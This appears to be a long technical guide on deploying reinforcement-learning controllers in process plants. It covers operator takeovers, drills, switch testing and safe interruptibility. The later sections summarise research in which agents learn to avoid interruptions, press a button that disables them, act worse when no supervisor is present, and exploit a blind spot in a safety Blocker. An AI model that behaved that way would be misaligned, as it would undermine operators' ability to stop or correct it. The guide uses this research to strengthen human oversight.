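A controller must sometimes differ from the fallback to save anything, but an engineer should be able to explain each recurring difference in one sentence, such as "the towers work harder so that the chillers can work less". According to Control Global, the engineers at Yokkaichi applied a similar rule before live operation. In a running plant, engineers can narrow the limits on the relevant setting until they find an explanation. Requiring an explanation would have been useful for the 47°F setpoint, because a technician can check "the chiller's sensor reads 2°F too high" with a thermometer.

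The list of worst hours should include the weather, the load, the controller in charge and its commands at the time. A list of ten hours a week is short enough for a person to read. If the same cause appears three weeks in a row, the engineers may want to add a trip condition or tighten a limit. If the hours have nothing in common, the controller may be operating too close to the limit.

Operators' remarks are harder to count, but they are often the first sign of unexpected behaviour. An operator may say that a pump "keeps hunting" or that the plant "feels late in the mornings" long before any limit is at risk. The log needs to include the time of each remark so that an engineer can find the commands the controller issued around then. Someone also has to reply to each remark, even if only to say that the behaviour is normal, or operators will soon stop making them.

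The number of overrides is a simple measure that usually falls over time. It can fall because the controller has improved, because operators have learned that its odd moves are harmless, or because they have stopped watching. To tell these causes apart, engineers can compare the number of overrides with the number of unusual actions, meaning those that differ from the fallback's by more than a set amount. The figures below are illustrative.

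| Month | Unusual actions | Overrides | Overrides per 100 unusual actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 12 | 30 |
| Sixth, if the controller has improved | 7 | 2 | 29 |
| Sixth, if the operators have changed | 40 | 2 | 5 |

The override count in the sixth month is the same in both cases. In the last row, the controller takes as many unusual actions as before, but operators step in far less often. This is good if they understand the actions and bad if they have stopped checking the screen, and the figures don't show which is true. The simplest way to find out is to pick a few unusual actions each week and ask the operators who were on shift whether they noticed them and what they thought was happening.

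Liveline's override rate has the same weakness. Operators who do not notice an odd setpoint will not override it, so a site with inattentive operators would report fewer rejected controllers than a site with careful ones. A company that compares its sites on this measure could rank the site with the least attentive operators as its best.

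## Preparing operators and testing the override

Operators who have stopped watching the screen won't use the override switch in time, even if it works. Others will see signs of a problem but hesitate because they aren't sure it's real or that they are allowed to act. Training and staffing reduce both failures, and drills measure how much they help.

### Why watching makes people worse at taking over

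Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that process plant engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. But operators who only watch gradually lose the skills and knowledge they need to take over.

Bainbridge argues that operators lose manual skill without practice, so an experienced operator becomes a beginner again. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings around its target. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is wrong with the process, so they need more skill than normal operation.

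Operators also need a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. In the time budget worked out earlier, the water reached its limit in 15 minutes, so an operator who first had to understand the plant would have no time left to act. This is another reason to hand control to the fallback controller where possible, since an operator running valves by hand needs a full picture of the process.

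Operators also lose attention. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators fill in a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A good controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot made up for a failing engine until it no longer could. The crew had not noticed, and the jet fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. An RL controller could similarly hide a chiller's slow loss of capacity by working the other chillers harder, which would keep the water at 44°F until they had no capacity to spare.

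### Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem

People who have been watching an automatic system are slower to notice its failures and worse at recovering from them than people who have been running the process themselves. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem* and often attribute it to a loss of *situation awareness*, the knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next.

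Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task using an expert system, software that gives advice based on programmed knowledge, and then made the software fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept also made a difference. They most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working things out themselves to passively receiving information.

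Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to clear moving boxes off a screen before they reached the centre. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer handed full control back three times, for a minute each. Students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. Endsley and Kaber (1999) appear to describe the same experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They found that the benefit existed only while the automation worked, and that people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well when it failed.

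Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured takeover times with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half of the students, the software resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs on converging paths, and the students decided what to do. The software missed six of 30 conflicts in both groups. Students with the more automatic version resolved about as many of the missed conflicts as the other group, but took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them.

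Students were also less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue was higher. With the two groups pooled, each point above a student's own average workload, on a ten-point scale, divided the odds by 1.75. For fatigue the factor was 1.4, but when the researchers analysed the groups separately, fatigue made a difference only for students with the less automatic version. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no such effect of workload, so these factors are uncertain.

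Some of these results apply better than others to a chiller plant or a distillation column. A 12-second delay is dangerous between aircraft but is little more than 1% of the time available when an operator has 15 minutes to respond. Kaber and Endsley's one-minute takeovers show little about an operator with that long to assess the situation.

In other ways, slow plants are probably worse. The simulated air traffic software failed about once every 15 minutes, and the students knew they had to look out for failures. An RL controller may run for weeks without trouble, so its operators expect none. Slow plants also take longer to show the effect of an action. If a change takes ten minutes to show up in the temperature, an operator with 15 minutes to respond sees the result of only one action and may overcorrect while waiting for it. Bainbridge's account of how operators lose manual skill should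 apply well here, since she was writing about process plants, but she argued from experience and gave no rate at which the skill fades.

### Control rooms with an AI adviser

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, came closer to plant conditions with a simulated formaldehyde factory that had 80 alarms. Their 48 volunteers were mostly chemical engineering students. One group worked from on-screen procedures, and the other also had an AI adviser. Within the adviser, a model based on physical equations identified the fault and a range of sensible settings, and an RL controller suggested an exact value. The adviser used that value only if it fell within the range.

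The volunteers dealt with three faults: a failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply and a failed temperature control. The table gives the average times in seconds.

| Fault | First action, no adviser | First action, with adviser | Main correction, no adviser | Main correction, with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
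| Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The adviser clearly sped up the first action in the first two cases and the main correction in the second. The other differences could be due to chance. Without the adviser, people took more than four and a half minutes on average to start dealing with the pressure fault, which meant switching a single valve from automatic to manual. The seven minutes that the time budget allows for noticing, deciding and switching are therefore not a long time.

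Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the adviser reduced workload, but the evidence is weak. Overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Frustration was lower with the adviser, and heart rate may have been slightly lower.

Volunteers with and without the adviser rated their own situation awareness similarly after each scenario, but those with the adviser scored significantly lower on questions the researchers asked during the scenario. People may not notice that they have lost track of what is happening, so a plant shouldn't rely on asking its operators whether they feel informed.

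Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) appear to analyse the same experiment in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. In their summary they report better situation awareness with the adviser, but in their introduction they warn that it may get worse. The answers people gave during the scenarios seem to be the better evidence.

In all three scenarios the fault was in the plant, and the AI helped people recover from it. But an override has to work when the AI itself is at fault. Operators who have come to rely on its advice have lost some awareness, and they cannot then use that advice to make up for the loss.

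### How drillers treated the advice

In 2022, the US oil and gas driller Patterson-UTI had a rule-based system that could shut down spare generators on its rigs, according to *Novel machine learning agent adds predictive capability to automated generator controls* (Whitfield, 2026). The system sometimes did so just before a rig needed more power, and drillers had to wait for the generators to restart. Many drillers disabled the automatic shutdowns or overrode them.

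The company then replaced the rules with an RL controller trained on two months of data from each of 104 rigs. It recommends starting or stopping a generator, and the driller accepts or dismisses the pop-up. In trials on nine rigs in 2023 and 2024, drillers ignored 5.9 fewer recommendations a day than under the old rules, according to Drilling Contractor (2026), the trade magazine that published Whitfield's article. Generator shutdowns fell by 2.3 a day, while the number of generators running stayed almost the same. As of March 2026, the company planned to put the controller on more rigs.

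The drop in ignored advice doesn't prove that drillers trusted the new controller more. The number of pop-ups fell too, and the magazine gives no total, so the share that drillers accepted may not have changed much. Even so, the company's lead data scientist said that people who get ten notifications a day learn to ignore them, and this applies to any control room.

### What operators need

The display should show what the RL controller is doing and the results it predicts. Bainbridge argued that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must decide by methods, and at a speed, that they can follow. Operators can't check a controller like BCOOLER this way, because it compared up to 100,000 candidates every five minutes, but they can compare its forecasts with what happens. An entry might read: "Chiller 2 setpoint from 43 to 44°F at 14:05. Supply water expected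 at 44.0°F at 14:20. Fallback rules would keep 43°F."

On the hot afternoon described earlier, the water warmed by 1°F an hour. If the controller predicted a constant temperature, each 15-minute forecast would have been 0.25°F too low. Nobody would notice one error that small, but a plot of the last twelve forecasts against the actual readings would show that all twelve were too low. The display should take the readings directly from the plant's control system, so that they stay visible when the RL software fails.

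Operators also need written examples of when to step in, and of when not to. One page is enough, and the engineers should write it with the operators during advisory mode. For a chiller plant it might include these:

| What the operator sees | What to do |
|---|---|
| The running chillers are at full power, the water is warming and the third chiller is off | Take over at once |
| The forecasts have been too low for an hour | Take over, then call the engineer |
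| One odd setpoint that the screen marks as an experiment, with steady readings | Leave it and note the time |
| A technician is about to open or restart a machine | Take over before the work starts |
| Two sensors disagree | Take over, and enter the cautious settings if the fallback controller uses the doubtful sensor |
| Anything unexplained that is moving a reading towards its limit | Take over |

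The last row matters most because, as Bainbridge points out, written procedures can't cover every possibility. She finds it ironic that plants train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

The same page should state that any operator on shift, including a temporary one at night, has the authority to stop the RL controller without asking anyone. The phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest that people ask for permission unless someone has told them clearly that they don't need it. Managers can check that operators understand this by asking each one whom they would have to call before using the switch, to which the right answer is nobody. The supplier's engineers may ask for the controller to be turned back on, but they shouldn't be able to require it.

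Operators will trust a promise not to blame them for needless takeovers only as long as managers keep it. The review after a takeover should start with what the controller did, and operators should hear what the engineers found. Managers shouldn't rank shifts by their number of takeovers or tie anyone's bonus to the energy saving, since either would discourage operators from using the switch.

### Enough people in the first weeks

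During the first weeks of closed-loop operation, someone's only job should be to watch the RL controller. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a flight simulator experiment that supports this. People who monitored the engines by hand detected more than 70% of the problems. When automation did the monitoring while they steered and managed the fuel, they detected far fewer of its failures. When supervising the automation was their only task, the drop disappeared.

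Keeping one extra person on duty round the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes five people if each works about 35 hours a week after leave and training. A plant that can't spare five people for a month can run the RL controller only on the day shift at first and use the fallback controller at night. The RL controller then needs more weeks to build up the same number of quiet hours, and its record won't include any nights.

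Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention still applies to a dedicated watcher, so two people should swap places regularly or the job should involve some thinking. The result from Endsley and Kiris suggests the second option. Every half hour, the watcher could write down predictions of the water temperature in 15 minutes and the controller's next action, then check them. A watcher who keeps guessing wrong has either lost track of the plant or found something that the engineers need to explain. But the watcher shouldn't redo every decision the controller makes. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

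### Regular spells of manual operation

To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggests letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that isn't possible. What they should practise depends on what takes over after the switch. In a chiller plant with a good fallback controller, the operator needs to know how the plant behaves under the fallback rules and how to enter the cautious settings. At a plant like Yokkaichi, the operator has to be able to work the valves.

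The extra steam used for manual practice is easy to estimate. The column at Yokkaichi used 40% less steam under the RL controller than by hand, so manual operation uses about 1.67 times as much. Running the column by hand for one hour in every 12-hour shift would raise total steam use by about 6%. If each of five operators practised for one hour a week instead, the increase would be about 2%. One four-hour session per operator each month would use roughly the same amount of steam and give better practice, because operators spend the first 15 to 30 minutes getting a feel for the process. The sessions should include changeable weather, since operators learn very little on a calm night.

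Training simulators are cheaper for slow processes than for fast ones because, according to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and only fast, accurate reactions need a realistic one. Plants that trained their RL controller in simulation already have a simulator, but operators who train on it will learn its errors too. If it underestimates how quickly a column responds to rain, both the controller and the operator will respond too late in a storm.

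New staff need this practice most. Bainbridge worried that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Operators who joined the Yokkaichi plant in the past four years may be in that position. It also makes sense to train supervisors, since operators call them when unsure.

### When operators take over too often

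Operators can also take over so readily that the RL controller never gets a fair test. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Gouraud and colleagues cite power plant operators who generally avoided the higher levels of automation because they "don't know what it is doing". The drillers who disabled Patterson-UTI's automatic shutdowns had a better reason, because the system was triggering them at the wrong times.

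Suppose operators take over twice a day during a 30-day trial, and each takeover lasts six hours because nobody re-enables the controller sooner. The RL controller then runs for 12 hours a day, in two spells. If the engineers leave out the first two hours of each spell, as BCOOLER's developers did, they get eight useful hours a day, or 240 in the month. If each takeover lasts one hour instead, they get 18 useful hours a day, or 540 in total. Shortening the takeovers more than doubles the useful data, and operators can still take over just as often.

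A takeover that reveals no fault should end soon, for example once the controller has run in shadow mode for an hour without an alarm. An engineer should investigate it the same day, because an operator who gets no explanation will take over again the next time.

Gaps in the conditions a trial covers do more harm than lost hours. If operators take over whenever it is hotter than 30°C outside, the trial may look successful but contain no evidence about how the controller performs on hot days. Before the trial, the engineers can list the conditions it has to cover, such as 20 hours above 30°C. On hot days, an engineer should sit next to the operator, who can still use the switch at any time. If the operators still take over every time, the plant isn't ready for closed-loop control in hot weather.

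Managers should never respond by making the switch harder to use. That would reduce the number of takeovers, including the necessary ones.

### Testing the switch before it matters

Engineers should run the first tests while the RL controller is still in shadow or advisory mode. They can connect the selection logic to a copy of the plant's control system, or to outputs that don't move any equipment, so that mistakes don't affect the plant, and check that every setpoint changes to the fallback value. They should then repeat the tests on the real plant on a mild day, with spare cooling capacity and someone ready at the equipment, before the RL controller runs the plant for longer than a test.

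Three injected faults cover the likeliest failures of the software and its connections:

- **Lost network.** The tester unplugs the RL server's cable. The control system should notice that the heartbeat has stopped and put the fallback controller in charge.
- **Crashed software.** The tester stops the program that computes the actions but leaves the server and everything else on it running. Switching off the whole server is easier, but it wouldn't show whether the heartbeat comes from the right program.
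- **Frozen sensor.** The tester holds one reading at its last value for the RL controller and the trip checks. The fallback controller and the safety system keep the live reading.

The testers must leave the safety instrumented system alone throughout, and they should agree beforehand on a temperature at which they will end the test.

This is a sample record for a chiller plant. All of its figures are illustrative, and the heartbeat timer is set to 30 seconds.

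| Test | Pass criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room switch | Equipment uses the fallback values within 5 seconds and the display changes | 2 seconds: pass |
| Switch in the remote operations centre | As above | 3 seconds: pass |
| Operator lowers one setpoint by hand | The value is still in force after three RL steps (15 minutes) | Still in force: pass |
| Lost network | Fallback in charge and alarm sounding within 35 seconds | 27 seconds: pass |
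| Crashed software | As above | No change after 10 minutes: **fail** |
| Frozen sensor | Trip within 5 minutes | 4 minutes 10 seconds: pass |
| RL software restarts | Fallback stays in charge until an operator re-enables the RL controller | Stayed in charge: pass |
| Bumpless transfer | No valve moves more than 2 percentage points in the first minute | Largest move 0.6 points: pass |

The crash test failed because a separate program was sending the heartbeat. The engineers move the heartbeat counter into the action program and repeat the lost-network and crashed-software tests. Without the crash test, the plant would have gone live with a heartbeat that detected network loss but not a controller crash.

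### Drills for the operators

A drill tests the people as well as the switch, so the crew shouldn't know when it will happen. Bainbridge recommends training with rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. For example, a tester could make the water warm up by sending the control system poor setpoints that appear to come from the RL controller. To keep the plant safe, the tester sets a drill limit 3°C below the real one and starts when the water is another 3°C below that. If the water reaches the drill limit before anyone reacts, the tester ends the drill. The shift supervisor knows about the drill and makes sure that any real fault during it gets attention.

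The control system's log records most of the times, and an observer notes when the operator first looks at the readings. The table compares two illustrative drills with the 13-minute time budget.

| Step | Budget (minutes) | Day crew | Night crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control system checks the temperature and raises the alarm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The operator notices the alarm and looks at the readings | 4 | 2 | 5 |
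| The operator decides to take control back | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The operator reaches and uses the switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The fallback controller acts and the water stops warming | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 16 |

The night crew fails the drill because the water, warming at 0.2°C a minute, peaks 0.2°C above the limit. The crew takes four minutes to decide and spends three of them on the phone to the supervisor. A clear statement of the operator's authority might have cut the total to 13 minutes, whereas a better button wouldn't have helped.

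The two crews' average of 13 minutes would have met the budget, but every crew should have to meet it, because a fault can happen on any shift. Times also varied widely in Mietkiewicz and colleagues' experiment. Volunteers with the adviser started to deal with the pressure fault after 107 seconds on average, but the standard deviation was 131 seconds, so some must have taken several minutes.

Some drills should include no alarm. The tester could have the RL controller's requests drift slowly in the wrong direction, without reaching any trip threshold, to see whether anyone notices. This is the hardest drill, and many crews will probably fail it at first. Their results show how much the plant depends on its automatic trips.

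A few successful drills are weak evidence that crews will respond correctly. If crews fail to respond correctly one time in ten, the figure HSE gives for well-designed systems, ten drills in a row will still go well about 35% of the time. It takes 29 drills without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in ten. Five crews that each drill once a quarter would need about a year and a half to complete them. Testing the switch alone is much faster. A script could operate it 300 times overnight on a copy of the control system, and 300 successes would show, with the same confidence, that its failure rate is below about 1% under the test conditions.

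More frequent drills would produce evidence sooner, but Bainbridge warns that artificially raising the failure rate would make operators distrust the system. The tester should tell the crew about each drill as soon as it ends. It should be logged as a drill so that nobody counts it as a real takeover.

### Repeating the tests after a change

A test covers only the software that was running at the time, so engineers have to repeat it when something changes. The table gives reasonable rules for what to repeat.

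| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The RL controller, through routine retraining | A scripted check of the switch, the heartbeat and the rejection of old readings |
| The RL software or its server | All three injected faults |
| The plant's control system, the network or the selection logic | Every test in the record, from both switches |
| The fallback controller's settings | Takeovers from states close to the operating limits, with the recovery time |
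| The display, the alarms or the members of a crew | A drill |

The scripted check can run before each new version goes live, even if the plant retrains its controller every day. The other tests need staff and an afternoon when the plant is quiet, so managers should plan that time as part of the change. Each test record should list the versions of the RL software, control system and fallback settings that it covers. If any of these versions no longer matches what is running, the plant should stay on its fallback controller until someone has repeated the tests.

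## How interventions affect learning

A takeover adds unusual data to the plant's records, and an RL controller that keeps learning in use then trains on that data. BCOOLER's developers retrained it daily on data that included the latest day, so a takeover on Monday afternoon could change how it ran the plant on Tuesday.

A controller whose policy is frozen, for example after training in simulation, behaves the same after a takeover as before it. Engineers who later retrain it on plant records face the same problem, but they have time to sort the data first.

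Interventions can teach the controller about its operators when it should be learning about the plant. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside now earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the staff only wanted to keep it dry.

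### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy, during which the robot follows an *interruption policy*, such as stopping or moving away from a cliff. In a plant, the fallback controller or the operator supplies that policy. A controller is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. It should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. The definition covers only what the controller learns, and the plant's own control system makes sure the switch works.

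Some common learning algorithms meet the definition and others don't. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate, *Q*, of the future reward from each action in each state. After every step they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

- Q-learning: target = reward + discount × *Q* of the **best** next action
- Sarsa: target = reward + discount × *Q* of the next action that **actually happened**

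Suppose an operator takes over after a step with zero reward, and the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, is 0.9. The best next action is worth 10, but the fallback controller's action is worth only 4. Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as without the takeover. Sarsa's target is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so it learns a much lower value for the action before the takeover.

This can change which action the controller chooses. If operators take over after that action half the time, its average target is 6.3 under Sarsa but 9 under Q-learning. Suppose a second action leads to a state where the best next action is worth only 8 but operators never step in. Its target is 7.2 under both algorithms. Q-learning still ranks the first action higher, while Sarsa switches to the second, which avoids operator intervention.

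Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. During an interruption, the update uses an action sampled from the controller's own policy instead of the action actually taken.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and a controller that can get from any state to any other. The size of the updates must shrink at a suitable pace, and the controller must keep trying every action in every state while its random exploration gradually fades out.

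A controller has to keep trying actions to learn, but if people always interrupt it in some state, it never tries its own actions there. In the proof, the controller therefore ignores some interruptions, with a probability that falls towards zero. One permitted schedule sets this probability to 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the number of steps. After a year of five-minute steps, the controller would still ignore about 9% of interruptions. The schedule can start from a smaller probability, but a plant needs a switch that works every time. With such a switch, the controller never learns how its own actions would have turned out in states where operators always take over. That seems acceptable, since operators don't want it in control there.

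Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, for which people would want the controller to prepare. The controller would also need to prepare in a plant that runs on its fallback controller one day a month, but if it learns as if nobody will interrupt it, it has no incentive to leave the plant in a convenient state for the switch.

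### Which algorithms ignore an override

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested the theory with neural networks in a small simulated environment. The agent had to go down a corridor to reach a goal, and one tile on the way stopped it half the time. A longer route crossed a button that disabled this interruption. A2C, which learns from its own current behaviour as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions.

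Rainbow did so only after the researchers changed its code to learn from the action carried out instead of the one it had proposed. Learning from the proposed action is an easy mistake to make in a plant. If the RL controller requests 47°F and an operator's override holds the setpoint at 42°F, the training data must pair the plant's response with 42°F. Otherwise, the controller learns that a 47°F setpoint produces very cold water.

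Engineers often divide algorithms into off-policy ones, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy ones, which learn about the policy they follow. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that this division doesn't predict how a controller responds to overrides, since one on-policy version of Sarsa ignores them just as off-policy Q-learning does. Methods that score a whole policy by its total reward, such as evolution strategies, give the controller an incentive to avoid overrides in any way it can. It might steer towards states where people seldom step in, or pick actions that a filter doesn't catch. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier whether the value the controller learns for an action depends on what happened after a takeover.

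Langlois and Everitt point out that algorithms that ignore overrides won't learn to avoid damaging their own equipment. If a controller wears out a valve by moving it too often, it keeps estimating the value of its actions as though the valve still responded to them.

### Several controllers at once

At Aramco's gas plant, several RL controllers share one process, so a takeover of one can affect what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Both cars get more reward for going fast, so Bob's car learns to follow closely, which makes Adam afraid to brake even though his brake still works.

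When several controllers learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the original definition of safe interruptibility no longer fits. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions not affect how each controller updates its estimates. Q-learning meets this requirement if every controller observes the actions of all the others and they all still explore enough, but not if each observes only its own actions. For example, an operator might take over the first section of a plant and raise the steam flow while the second section's controller is moving a valve. That controller then observes the temperature rise and attributes it to its own valve.

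A signal after each step can tell every controller whether anyone was interrupted, so that all of them can drop that step from their training data. Dropping steps is safe only if the decision to interrupt didn't depend on how the step turned out. Suppose an action makes a process overheat one time in five, and operators take over each time it does. If engineers delete those steps, the action will appear never to cause overheating in the remaining data. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that deleting interrupted histories can bias learning. Engineers can safely delete data from a takeover for planned maintenance, but they need to keep the steps that led a worried operator to take over.

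### Treating a takeover as a warning

An operator who takes over may know something the controller doesn't, and a controller that ignores the takeover loses that information. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns from human interventions. A person watched every frame while RL software learned a video game, and blocked any action that would cause an outcome the researchers had declared catastrophic. Each time, the system substituted a safe action and gave the software a penalty. After about four and a half hours, there were enough examples to train a second neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking.

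In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden outcomes were simple, no catastrophes happened. In Road Runner, where they were more varied, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier Blocker for that game had failed after 16 million frames, when the software found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger and dying earned extra points. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, the average death rate fell by a factor of 20.

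Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them never eliminated catastrophes, because the software repeatedly lost what it had learned about how bad they were. In Pong, attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per game when learning was turned off. Such forgetting is a reason to keep limits and trips in place even after a controller has behaved well for a long time.

Human labour grows as catastrophes become rarer. In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. The labour was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Software that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one about every 100,000 observations, which would raise the labour to 110 days. A plant with one real takeover a month would need ten years to collect 120 examples.

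Research since then has mostly involved robots, which fail often enough to provide examples. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes how one widely used system, HIL-SERL, stores people's corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's ordinary experience. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), the system records the time of each takeover and trains on the installer's actions like any other data. Installers step in only for safety or recovery, and leave mildly inefficient moves alone.

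Three studies from 2026 show what can go wrong when a controller learns from takeovers:

- **Avoiding takeovers is not the same as doing the job.** Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained software to land a simulated spacecraft, with a supervisor who stopped it when it came down too fast. Software that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground. Their remedy also penalises departures from an earlier policy that already knew something about landing. In a chiller plant, the equivalent failure is a controller that runs all three chillers all day so that nobody ever complains.
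- **The last action before a takeover may not be the cause.** Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot. People stepped in when progress had stalled for a while, not in response to one bad action, and their corrections were often poor. If an RL controller switches off a chiller at 13:10 and an operator takes over at 14:00, a penalty on the 13:55 setpoint teaches the wrong lesson.
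- **Operators' habits can leak into the controller's values.** Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a robot hand to predict takeovers and steer away from them, but kept the prediction out of its estimates of future reward. The robot succeeded in 85 to 100% of trials on five tasks, against 60 to 83% for a similar system without the learned model that makes these predictions. On one task, the share of steps under human control fell from 11.3% to 1.8%. One operator did all the supervising by a fixed rule, which five shifts in a control room won't do.

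Rewarding corrections can also teach a controller to provoke takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for the actions people take during interventions, so that it tries similar ones. In the earlier example, a bonus of 8 would raise the value of the operator's action from 4 to 12. If the update used that value, the target for the action before the takeover would rise from 9 to 10.8, and the controller would learn to choose that action. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two sets of estimates and leaving the bonus out of the set that passes value back to earlier steps.

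Some interventions express a preference that a controller should learn. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) reports that a system that learned comfort preferences from occupants' feedback needed few manual overrides. An occupant who turns up the thermostat wants a warmer room, but a control room operator who takes over may only want time to look at what is happening.

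### BCOOLER's training data

Luo and colleagues trained BCOOLER only on data from its own time in control, because the fallback rules had varied their settings too little. This also excludes the hours after a takeover from the training data, which partly protects the controller from the takeover's effects, although that wasn't the reason for the choice.

Actions taken just before a takeover can still distort learning. BCOOLER's networks learned from the plant's behavior in the 15 minutes after each action, so unless engineers shorten those windows, some include time under the fallback controller. For example, if a plant uses 450 kW under the RL controller and 500 kW under the rule-based fallback, the average for an action five minutes before a takeover is (450 + 500 + 500) ÷ 3 = 483 kW. The action then appears to use 7% more power than it did.

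The error in the temperature data is more dangerous. Suppose the supply water would have reached 45.2°F, over its 45°F limit, but the operator's takeover stopped it at 44.9°F. The training data then show that the controller's action kept the water within its limit, so the controller learns that the takeover wasn't needed.

A Q-learning-style update would avoid the first error because it replaces what happened after the takeover with the controller's own estimate. Luo and colleagues did not use one because off-policy learning from stored data is known to be troublesome, the limits needed the highest or lowest reading over the whole window, and each update would have required a large search. Engineers with a system like BCOOLER can correct the records instead.

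### What to do with the records

Engineers who want to train on the plant's records need to extend the log of control changes to cover every step. For each step, the log should show who was in control, what the RL controller requested and what the equipment received. It should also mark each takeover as planned, precautionary, a drill or a response to a fault. Data from drills with fake setpoints should never enter training. The table shows an illustrative takeover at 14:10, with a 15-minute window after each action.

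| Step | In control | RL request | Applied | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:55 | RL controller | 44°F | 44°F | Keep in full, since the window ends at 14:10 |
| 14:00 and 14:05 | RL controller | 44°F | 44°F | Keep, but average the energy only up to 14:10 and treat the highest temperature as a minimum |
| 14:10 to 14:25 | Operator | 44°F | 42°F | Keep if useful, paired with 42°F |
| From 14:30 | Fallback controller | 44°F | 43°F | Store separately |

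Treating the temperature as a minimum means that training corrects the network if it predicts less than 44.9°F, but not if it predicts 45.2°F.

Whether to train on data from other controllers depends mainly on how much the settings vary. Even a short spell of manual control may provide a lot of useful data if the operator tries 42°F and then 41°F. Leaving out all fallback data creates gaps in the training data. BCOOLER's gaps were small because it ran on alternate days in most kinds of weather. In permanent use, if operators always take over on hot days, each new version will have to extrapolate from milder ones. Engineers can train one version with the fallback data and one without, then install whichever does better in the tests that change one setting at a time.

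A takeover shouldn't count as ordinary low reward, such as a 100-point deduction, because Q-learning's resistance to interruptions doesn't extend to penalties that depend on who is watching. In another test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, taking a shortcut lost the agent 30 points only when a supervisor was present. Both algorithms learned to take it when the supervisor was away, including Rainbow, which had ignored the off switch. A plant controller that receives the time of day as an input could learn to run closer to its limits at night, when fewer people are there to take over.

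Penalising the physical problem, such as water close to its limit, whenever it occurs is safer than penalising the takeover. Once engineers understand a takeover, they can turn it into a test. If the water was about to exceed 45°F, they should install a later version only if it predicts this from the same readings. This preserves the operator's warning without rewarding the controller for avoiding the operator.

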